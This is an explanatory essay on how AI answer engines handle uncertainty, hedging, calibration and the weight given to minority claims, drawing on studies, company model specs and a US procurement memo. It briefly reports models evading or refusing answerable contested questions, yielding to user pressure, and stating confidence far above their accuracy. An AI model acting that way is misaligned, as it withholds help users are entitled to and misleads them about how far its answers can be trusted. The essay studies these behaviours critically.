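In *Artificial Barriers to Intelligence*, Stanley describes asking a chatbot whether selection by merit and selection by quota are compatible. It first replied that the topic was nuanced and that people define merit differently. When Stanley asked again, it answered that the two principles conflict if merit means individual achievement and quotas ignore it. The second reply still contains a condition, but the reader can learn from it what the answer depends on.

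In October 2025, Stanley asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 ten contested questions, nine times each. The models evaded 31% to 78% of the time. When Stanley then asked for a direct answer, they gave one in 39% to 80% of those cases. Stanley argues that if the models had really been uncertain, they would have remained so after the follow-up, so they must have been suppressing answers they could give.

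A direct second answer doesn't necessarily mean that the first was evasive, because the model may have dropped a reasonable doubt under pressure to go along with the user. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to explicit contradiction, while Gemini 3 Pro was much more stable. Stanley compared topics that seemed likely to cause evasion with photosynthesis and Pythagoras' theorem, which have textbook answers. Equally unsettled questions without a political side would have been a fairer comparison.

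### What should "likely" mean?

Calibration is the match between how confident an engine sounds and how often it is right. Suppose an engine uses "likely" for claims it gives a 70% chance of being true. If it is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 claims it calls likely will be true. If only 45 are, the engine is overconfident. If 95 are, it is underconfident, and its hedging has made people doubt claims they could have relied on.

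Besides being well calibrated, a helpful engine has to express more doubt about the claims that turn out to be false. If 70% of the claims an engine discusses are true, it could call every one of them "likely" and be perfectly calibrated, but the word wouldn't help users tell the true claims from the false ones.

The Brier score accounts for both problems. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, squares the difference between that number and the stated probability, and averages the results, so lower scores are better. Giving 70% to a true claim scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, while giving it to a false claim scores 0.49. An engine that always answers "50%" gets 0.25. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and their scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't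 always better than older ones.

Some recent models are still clearly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% for most of its answers and was right about 82% of the time. A user who trusted that figure would expect about 2 wrong answers in 100 and get about 18. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

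Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report a much larger gap. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open mathematics problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of the problems. The selection probably exaggerates the gap, because picking the problems with the highest estimates tends to pick overestimates. The model generally gave higher estimates to the problems it went on to resolve, so the estimates had some value for ranking problems, though they were poor as probabilities.

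Researchers can only measure calibration on claims whose truth they know. If an engine labels an untested herbal blend "likely" to work, nobody can yet score that label. An engine that is well calibrated on trivia may still be poorly calibrated on minority claims.

Readers also have to understand the words roughly as the engine uses them. According to earlier research cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven such expressions. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but gave "possible" about 51% on average, compared with 37% in a review of human studies.

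Those numbers describe how models interpret the words, which could differ from how they use them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to include words of doubt in their answers, and scored those words using a table of what people take them to mean. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance in the eighth, where GPT-4o solved school mathematics problems.

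Percentages are less ambiguous than labels such as "high confidence," and most people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) preferred them. But many also thought a confidence rating wasn't enough by itself. A precise percentage doesn't help much if it is 16 points too high, and readers can't tell from it what to check.

### Do answers hedge less after a search?

In their comparison of Google and OpenAI systems, Huang and colleagues also counted the tentative words in the answers, such as "maybe" and "perhaps," and the words of certainty, such as "always" and "never."

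| | GPT-4o-mini without search | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words, share of all words | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Certain words, share of all words | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Ratio of certain to tentative words | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average length of an answer, in words | 87 | 140 | 83 |

The share of tentative words was 40% lower in GPT-4o-mini with search than in GPT-4o-mini without it, and 60% lower in AI Overviews than in GPT-4o-mini without search. AI Overviews run on a different model, Google's Gemini, so the 60% difference could come from the model or from Google's instructions as well as from searching.

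Confident language also fell, by roughly 30% and 50%, although Huang and colleagues describe it as preserved. Its ratio to tentative language rose because tentative language fell faster. Multiplying average answer length by the average rate of tentative words gives about 2.2 tentative words per GPT-4o-mini answer without search and 2.1 with it. Search therefore seems to have added a lot of unhedged text without removing many hedges. The average AI Overview had fewer than one tentative word.

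Word counts can't show whether the missing hedges were warranted. Suppose a model without search writes that a film "may have come out in 1994," then searches and confirms the date. Dropping "may" improves the answer. But if a medical page says a supplement "may reduce" the risk of a disease and the answer says it "reduces" the risk, dropping "may" introduces an error. The count changes by one word in both cases.

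To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare each statement with its source or check whether it is true. Huang and colleagues may be right that the answers are more assertive than their sources warrant, but they didn't check individual hedges this way. Their queries were also mostly requests for facts, many of which need no hedge once the engine has found the answer.

### Do models back down when the user is skeptical?

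A model might also hedge because the user sounds doubtful. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether skeptical users could push models into false balance on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The study collected 135,000 responses to single prompts from three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). The question stayed the same while extra text made the user sound neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical or strongly skeptical.

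None of the models gave falsely balanced answers. When the user was strongly skeptical about climate change, Llama's answers became more assertive, and their rate of phrases affirming the consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen also affirmed the consensus more often but in a softer tone, which Cheon calls "surface hedging." Mistral's answers barely changed. The evidence on climate change is the same whoever asks, so Qwen's softer tone didn't reflect doubt about the evidence. It may have been just politeness, but a reader could easily mistake it for uncertainty.

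The results for vaccines were less reassuring. When the prompt contained a vaccine myth, strong skepticism lowered Llama's rate of consensus phrases by 0.050, but for climate myths it raised the rate by 0.133. This is evidence that Llama rebutted the vaccine myths more weakly, but not that it accepted them. The measure counts phrases, so it has some of the same problems as word counts in AI answers. Qwen didn't show the same reversal.

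After five turns of growing skepticism about climate change, Llama stated basic facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly, so the average of the two hardly changed. Cheon used a modest number of questions for this part, so the size of these shifts is uncertain.

Cheon didn't test larger commercial models. *Certainty robustness* challenged some of them, but not on consensus science, and the companies have since released newer models. It therefore isn't clear whether today's chatbots give a skeptical parent a weaker answer about vaccines.

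### A caveat in the sixth paragraph

Even a justified hedge can come too late. In its 2026 test of chatbots, NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report by the French magazine *Le Point* and went on to describe it. *Le Point* had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine.

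Meta AI's first caution came in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats," where it wrote that it hadn't found official confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays "in public reporting yet." It repeated the caution at the end. Anyone who stopped after five paragraphs would have seen only the false claim, apparently backed by a well-known magazine.

Another problem is that the caveat questioned whether officials had confirmed the number rather than whether *Le Point* had reported the story. The word "yet" even suggests that confirmation might be coming. A better answer would have opened by saying that the video was fake or, if the engine couldn't establish that, that it couldn't find the supposed article.

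NPR didn't count answers of this kind as successful debunks. To qualify, an answer had to challenge the claim at the beginning, analyze it accurately somewhere in the text and reach the right conclusion. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than none, but doubted that companies should get much credit for an answer that repeats a falsehood several times before saying "maybe". NPR didn't test how the placement of caveats affected readers, but a late caveat probably doesn't help people who stop reading before it.

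### What uncertain wording does to readers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured how hedges affect people's reliance on an answer engine. In the study, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw a fictional engine's replies, four right and four wrong. For some, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems." Others saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems."

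The first-person hedges reduced agreement with the engine from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects (77.6% agreement and 67.9% correct), and neither was statistically significant. People who saw no AI replies got 74.2% right, so the hedges mostly undid harm the engine had caused.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether a reply was right. It could still help by making people check. The next table shows how often participants answered correctly with and without a hedge on the reply.

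| Type of hedge | Engine right, no hedge | Engine right, hedge | Engine wrong, no hedge | Engine wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge cost 3.0 percentage points when the engine was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. If e is the engine's error rate, hedging every answer would change readers' accuracy by:

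8.4e − 3.0(1 − e)

On these figures, indiscriminate hedging helps only if the engine's error rate, e, is above 3.0/11.4, or about 26%. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a result from an engine that was wrong half the time may not carry over to a more accurate one.

Hedges should inform users better when they appear only on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by having researchers, who knew which of an AI partner's replies were wrong, hedge exactly those. People's acceptance of the wrong replies fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct replies did not change significantly. When hedges were instead placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 were on correct replies. Acceptance then fell by similar amounts for correct and wrong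 replies, and neither drop was statistically significant.

Hedging a correct answer can make it less likely to correct a user's beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. Neutral responses moved ratings an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position, while hedged versions with the same content moved them 10.6 points. People also moved away from the AI's position more often after a hedged response (22.7% of the time, against 17.6% after a neutral one). The AI was always right about the factual claims, so a response that persuaded people less about those also corrected them less. But the averages also include the opinions, which had no correct answer.

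Hedging can make a false claim more believable. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5. When the fact-check of a false headline expressed uncertainty, belief in the headline was 9.12 percentage points higher, and willingness to share it 9.77 points higher, than among people who saw no fact-check. Overall, the ChatGPT fact-checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, though fact-checks written by humans did.

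The pattern of ChatGPT's verdicts may help explain this. ChatGPT was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines but only two of the 20 false ones, and it called the other 18 false. So 87% of the headlines it was unsure about were true. A reader who had seen it reject many headlines could reasonably take "unsure" as a mild endorsement, much as people trusted unlabelled headlines more when others had warnings. The wording may also have contributed, since these verdicts often contained phrases such as "It is possible that." But the rise in belief was measured on only two headlines, and something about those stories could also explain it.

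The exact wording of a hedge can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's." All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may be noise.

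More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted the experiment by Kim and colleagues for 192 people, replacing the hedges with visual scores for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. None improved accuracy. Word-level scores raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and step-level scores cut the share of questions on which people clicked a source link from 55.7% to 31.8%. People may take a detailed display of doubt as a sign that someone has already checked the answer. The researchers suspect that the scores didn't help partly because the model that produced them was overconfident.

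Explaining why an answer is uncertain doesn't always help the user. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining an AI system's uncertainty made no difference to how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the system. They were, however, less confident when the system itself was less certain. An explanation might still help someone decide what to check, which confidence ratings don't measure.

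The comments Kim and colleagues collected suggest that people notice whose doubt a hedge expresses. Participants who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely to blame the engine's limits than those who saw "It's not clear" (20.7% against 7.4%). The latter group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. "It's not clear" would be wrong for vaccines and autism, where the evidence is clear even if an engine has failed to find it. For the herbal blend, "I'm not sure" would mislead, because it suggests that a better engine might find the answer.

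## How much room should an answer give a minority claim?

An answer engine has to decide how much space to give a minority claim, as well as how certain to make it sound. The claim could get several paragraphs, a clause or nothing. In an AI Overview of about 83 words, a 20-word sentence takes up almost a quarter of the text.

An engine could follow one of three simple rules: give each side equal space, give each position space in proportion to its support among experts, or base the space on what the user asked. The table shows each rule applied to one example of each kind of minority claim.

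| Claim | Equal space | Space in proportion to expert support | Space according to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism (contradicts strong evidence) | Makes a rejected claim look evenly disputed | Leaves too few words to explain the rejection | Works for a neutral question, fails if the question assumes the link |
| A herbal blend shortens colds (untested) | Invents a dispute that nobody has had | Makes "untested" look like "rejected" | Works if the answer mentions the lack of trials |
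| Gravity needs a new law, not dark matter (in live dispute) | Makes a small group look like half the field | Leaves no room for the group's evidence | Works for a question about the theory, gives little help with a general one about galaxies |
| Zoos should not exist (rests on values) | Works if there are only two sides | Has no relevant experts to count | Tends to repeat the leaning of the question |

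The proportional rule leaves minority claims too little room in a short answer, even though it sounds the most scientific. Suppose 97% of the relevant experts reject a claim. In a 100-word answer, the claim gets three words, which isn't enough to state it, let alone explain why most experts think it is wrong. If 5% of astronomers favored modified gravity (an invented figure), it would get ten words in a 200-word answer. That is enough to name the theory, but not to describe the measurements of galaxies that make some physicists take it seriously.

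Counting experts also can't distinguish the herbal blend from the vaccine claim. Almost no doctors endorse either, but researchers have tested only the vaccine claim.

Letting the question decide how much room a minority claim gets solves some of this problem. Someone who asks what supporters of modified gravity believe should get an answer that is mostly about modified gravity. The rule fails when the question itself contains a mistake. A literal reply to "What evidence shows that vaccines cause autism?" would be a list of bad studies. Engines seem prone to such replies, as Venkit and colleagues found with charged debate questions.

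A better approach is to use the question to decide how much to write about a claim, and the evidence to decide how to describe it. Counting words is a poor way to check whether an answer is fair, because an answer can spend nine-tenths of its words on a claim and still reject it, as a good debunking does.

### What two-sided coverage does to readers

Most of the evidence on false balance comes from journalism. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) analyzed 636 articles on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In about 53% of them, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. Another 35% covered both views but emphasized the human contribution. The rest were split almost evenly between those that presented only the human contribution and those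 that presented only doubts about it.

The reporters were following an ordinary professional norm that a fair story quotes both sides. The norm works well for a dispute between two political parties, but in climate reporting it gave readers a picture of the science that became less accurate as the evidence grew. Newspapers later improved a great deal. McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?*, found that about 90% of the coverage they sampled from five countries between 2005 and 2019 accurately represented the human role in climate change.

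Psychologists have also tested how news articles affect what readers believe. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one only claims for it, one only claims against it, and one covered an unrelated topic. People who read the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism. They were also more likely to think that medical experts were divided, and this belief statistically accounted for the link between the article and their lower certainty.

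Two opposing quotations would have this effect on a reader who assumes that the reporter chose the experts more or less at random. If 95 of 100 experts agree on something and a reporter picks two of them at random, the chance of getting one from each side is about 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. If the experts are evenly split, the chance is about 50%. A reader who makes that assumption and sees one expert from each side therefore has good reason to suspect an even split. But reporters look for a dissenter rather than choosing at random.

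In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether it helps to tell readers the real numbers. Everyone in the experiments saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Those who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts overall, and their ratings distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on high-consensus issues. The argument about random picks can't excuse this, because the participants already had the full count and the comments added nothing to it.

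Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, found that two-sided coverage of climate change lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree. A statement about the weight of the evidence partly reversed this effect.

These results support the evidence-weighted answer over false balance, but they suggest that adding one sentence about the consensus to an otherwise even debate isn't enough. An answer engine would probably do better to begin with the state of the evidence and then describe the minority claim, instead of giving each side a spokesperson. This is an inference, because the experiments used news articles and expert comments rather than answer engines.

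The experiments also used issues on which the researchers knew what the experts thought. Readers who came to see less expert agreement on vaccines and climate change were mistaken. But an article about modified gravity should leave readers aware of some disagreement among experts.

### Due weight

Wikipedia's editors have worked on this problem for two decades, and their solution is a policy called due weight. An article should represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. A view's support among the general public or Wikipedia's own editors doesn't count.

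Wikipedia's policy includes a rough test. An editor should be able to support a majority view easily from standard reference works, and to name prominent supporters of a view held by a significant minority. A view held by only a tiny minority generally doesn't belong in the main article, although it may have its own. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't discuss modern believers in a flat Earth, but Wikipedia has a long article about them.

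Wikipedia editors apply proportion within each topic, so a minority view can get thousands of words on its own page, as long as that page makes clear how experts regard it. Asking an answer engine directly about a claim is a lot like opening that separate page. An answer to "What causes autism?" should say little or nothing about vaccines, whereas an answer to "Do vaccines cause autism?" should give a full account of the claim.

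Due weight is less useful for untested claims. If no reliable source has written about the herbal blend, editors leave it out of the article, which is fine for an encyclopedia. An answer engine can't leave it out, because the user has asked about the blend and needs to know that nobody has tested it. Due weight also depends on editors agreeing about which sources are reliable. They argue about this on public discussion pages, and anyone can read them and the article's full history. Users of an answer engine have no comparable record to read.

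### What AI companies tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has the most detailed public rules. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but it should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

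OpenAI says its model should give the strongest arguments for all significant views on a topic and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support." This is close to due weight, but it combines two standards that can conflict. For example, modified gravity has moderate evidence but little acceptance, while many folk remedies are widely accepted without evidence. OpenAI doesn't explain which standard should take priority, or whose acceptance counts.

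The company also rules out "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. The model may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but it shouldn't issue a blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user. If a parent asked about vaccines and autism, the model could therefore say bluntly what the studies found, but it couldn't lecture the parent.

In a section headed "No topic is off limits," OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject is itself a kind of agenda, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. The company treats evasive omission as a violation too. For a question about Tiananmen Square, it rejects both a flat refusal and an answer that describes the square as a site of national celebrations without mentioning the 1989 massacre. Elsewhere it counts withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission.

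OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) makes this openness conditional on the model not causing significant harm to the user or others. "No topic is off limits" is also only a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the company's system. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), context alone can override guidelines, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI promises not to use hidden instructions to undermine objectivity in ChatGPT itself.

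Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In one of the company's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer is "No" followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know that the developer changed the default. A one-sided answer on a values question could therefore follow OpenAI's rules and still mislead the user.

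The rules keep changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on August 18, 2026, that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Such premises are the weakness of letting the question decide how much room a minority claim gets, so more guidance on them is sensible.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) concede that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. They still generally prefer judgment, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. They don't want "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, and they maintain that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

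Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives on contested questions. It treats deliberately vague answers as dishonest, which would cover many of the "it's complex" replies Stanley complained about. Askell and colleagues also allow Claude to disagree with official scientific or government bodies when the evidence supports it. This matters when official bodies contradict each other, as the CDC and the WHO do on vaccines and autism. But a model that misjudged the evidence could also reject a sound official position.

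Google and xAI give less guidance. Google says it aims for AI Mode's answers not to seem to take a position on disputed topics, but it leaves open which topics count as disputed. xAI publishes its standing instructions for Grok. In July 2025, it told the model to look for sources representing all parties on current events and subjective claims, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, but removed that line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. The instruction to distrust the media is also a rule about weight, since it lowers the standing of one kind of source without explaining what should replace it.

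All of these documents describe intentions. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully follow its own rules, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests to measure how closely they do. It is easier for an outsider to compare an answer with a written rule about proportion than to show that a model has exercised poor judgment.

### What the US government requires

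In July 2025, the federal government announced that it would buy only "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a later memo from the White House budget office, gives detailed guidance on what the two terms mean. Truth-seeking models give truthful answers to factual questions, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity," and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Neutral models don't manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas."

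Developers also may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts the judgment or can readily see it. This wording could permit a model with an openly stated viewpoint but not one with a hidden viewpoint.

The truth-seeking principle suits claims that are untested or still disputed, because it requires a model to express uncertainty only where the evidence is uncertain. An engine that described the evidence on vaccines and autism as contradictory would violate it. But Vought doesn't define "ideological dogma" or explain who decides which information is reliable. He also doesn't say what a model should do when a federal agency's website conflicts with the weight of the evidence.

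The memo covers only models that federal agencies buy, so it doesn't regulate the answers the public gets from ChatGPT or Gemini. National security systems are exempt, though they are encouraged to comply where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and include a way for employees to report answers that break the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) restated in May that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

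The most useful part of the memo may be the paperwork. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents, such as the usage policy and a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. They can also ask for the standing instructions for handling incomplete, contradictory or ambiguous information, the types of output that safety filters block, and the results of tests that put matched political questions to the model from both sides. Auditors have had to guess at these details, but the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them.

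A seller that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract, which gives companies a reason to take the principles seriously. The effects might spread beyond government, because companies often sell similar models to agencies and the public. The risk of losing a contract could also make companies cautious about any answer that an official might regard as ideological, and governments can influence answers this way without ordering any changes.

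### How easily do sources change a model's position?

Written rules about proportion assume that a model has a stable view of how strong each position is. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how much that view depends on the text the model is given. They used 107 debates from the Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, on subjects from gun control to whether golf is a sport, with about a thousand human-written arguments. Models had to answer a neutral question by choosing between two positions. They were given either no arguments, arguments for one side only, an equal number for each side, or three for one side and one for the other.

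The researchers tested five models on all 107 issues and four more on only the ten where the first five disagreed most. They asked each question in six neutral wordings and repeated each wording 15 times, so random variation is unlikely to explain the large shifts.

Models' answers generally shifted towards the side with more arguments. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favored removal every time when given only arguments for removal, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. With three arguments for removal and one against, it favored removal 93.3% of the time.

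A single argument could also outweigh three others. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, its answers opposed the law every time. When one argument in favor was added, they opposed it 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single contrary argument moved answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

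Giving each view a proportional share of the answer is difficult because an engine can only work from the pages it has retrieved, and three pages against one may reflect good publicity more than good evidence. Triedman and Shmatikov point out that whoever controls a source the engine treats as authoritative can influence the engine's position. Collins and colleagues showed an extreme version of this with fringe physics papers.

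The models' flexibility had limits, though. Average scores on the full set of issues were between 5 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 100 that counted a shift only when the model's most common answer flipped. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time before seeing any arguments. Some shifts went against the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, became 12.2% more favorable to a TikTok ban after reading arguments against one.

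In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4 refused to pick a side on gun control 83.3% of the time and on reparations for slavery 74.4% of the time when it was given no arguments. The refusals disappeared when the researchers added arguments, even balanced ones. An answer engine that searches first nearly always has arguments to draw on, so testing the model alone could badly overstate how often users meet refusals.

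Most of these issues are matters of opinion, and the test made the models pick a side. A model that chose "against" might still write a fair two-sided answer if allowed to. The results therefore show how sources affect a model's leaning, but not how much space it would give each view. Newer models may also behave differently.

### Neutral answers, less neutral judges

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave models an explicit way to stay neutral. They collected about 900 contested questions from ten datasets, covering moral dilemmas, manners, matters of taste, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems such as whether parallel universes exist. Where a dataset included people's answers, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

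Five models then took on three roles. As answerers, they could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As judges, they compared or scored two short opposing arguments and could declare a tie. In debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third picked a winner or called a tie.

The models were most neutral when they answered questions, especially about controversial topics, matters of taste and unsolved problems. When they compared two arguments instead, every model was less neutral on every dataset. They gave verdicts even on unsettled scientific questions, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. Studies of this have had mixed results, but the models judging the arguments tended to default to "no." A user who got that verdict would think the claim had been rejected, when it is still unsettled.

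It matters that models are worse at judging debates, even though ordinary users rarely ask them to, because companies use models as judges to train other models. If a judge prefers answers that take its own side on an open question, training could gradually teach the next model to take that side too. Radharapu and colleagues warn that a model's neutrality when answering may be only a facade, though they didn't train any models to test whether the bias carries over.

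How neutral the models were also depended on the question format. In an early trial without a neutral option, GPT-4o often picked one of the two positions. The researchers added the option to give the models the best chance of staying neutral. Users don't normally add "or is this debatable?" to their questions, so the scores may overstate how balanced real answers are.

A deeper problem with using neutrality as the goal is that it can hide evidence. One of the benchmark's questions is "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" People disagree about this, but historians and geneticists have relevant evidence that a neutral answer would hide. Radharapu and colleagues accept that people may disagree about whether a question belongs on the list, and that a neutral answer isn't always the right response to disagreement.

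### Do answers cover the range of views?

An answer can be neutral and still leave out most of what people think. It might give one argument for zoos and one against, and ignore people who would keep them only for endangered species. A simple way to measure this is:

coverage = viewpoints represented in the answer ÷ significant viewpoints on the question

If people hold five distinct views about zoos and an answer includes two, its coverage is 0.4. Researchers call an answer that covers the whole range of reasonable views "Overton pluralistic," after the Overton window, the range of positions people consider acceptable in public debate.

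In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,200 Americans to rate how well answers from eight models represented their own views on 60 questions. The researchers grouped participants by viewpoint and checked whether each group felt represented. The models' average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every group felt represented.

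A perfect score isn't always desirable, so that result may be less poor than it looks. The measure counts a view held by a few people the same as one held by most, so an answer could improve its score by adding fringe positions. It also measures whether people feel represented, and someone might feel represented by a sentence that flatters their opinion but misstates the facts. Full coverage of whether vaccines cause autism would include the false claim that they do. Coverage is best suited to questions about values, where no view can be shown to be false.

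It could be adapted to scientific disputes by counting the positions that published researchers defend instead of those the public holds. That would include modified gravity and exclude a flat Earth, but someone would have to draw up the list of positions.

### Who decides what is settled?

Under every approach here, someone has to decide whether a claim is disproven, untested, disputed or a matter of values before the engine can give it due weight. A company that gets this wrong can make a good claim look foolish to hundreds of millions of people. Companies have made such mistakes before, as when Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made.

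One reply is that refusing to decide doesn't avoid the problem. An engine that gives each side equal space still has to choose which positions count as sides, and few people would want it to include the claim that the Earth is flat. Refusing to answer is also a decision, as OpenAI argues, because it leaves the dominant view in place. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks neutrality needs no judgment, but it doesn't show that a company should make that judgment.

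Another reply is to publish the rules so that people can dispute them. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values, and that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe," people would have no way to debate where the limits should be. Written rules help, but applying them still takes judgment. Two people could agree that attention should follow "acceptance and evidential support" and still disagree about how widely accepted or well supported modified gravity is.

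The most convincing reply, to my mind at least as the evidence stands, would be to make each decision less final.

An engine can describe a claim, rate the evidence and give the reason for the rating in two or three sentences. The reason gives readers something to check if the rating is wrong. They can check "large studies in several countries have looked for a link and found none", but not "experts reject this". If the engine wrongly treats the matter as settled and leaves the claim out, readers can't discover the mistake from the answer.

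The false balance experiments suggest that merely presenting a dissenting voice can make experts seem more divided than they are. An engine therefore shouldn't add a minority claim that the user didn't ask about and that wouldn't change the conclusion. The risk is easier to justify when the user asks about the claim, because they have already encountered it.

The split between the CDC and the WHO shows how this could work. An engine that only counted official bodies would find that they disagree and might call the question open. One that examined their reasons could tell a parent what evidence each body relied on. The engine would still be judging which body to believe, but the parent could see the basis for that judgment.

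## Do answer engines pass on more falsehoods than search results?

Many people who ask an answer engine a question would otherwise have used a search engine, which can return links that repeat the same false claims. An error rate for chatbots alone therefore doesn't show whether those people are better or worse off. The most useful direct comparison so far is a July 2026 test in which the US public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put the same questions to chatbots and search engines.

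### The same 30 questions for chatbots and search engines

NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, with a fact-check of each. For every story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true. When Russia shelled a historic monastery in June, for instance, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, so one leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

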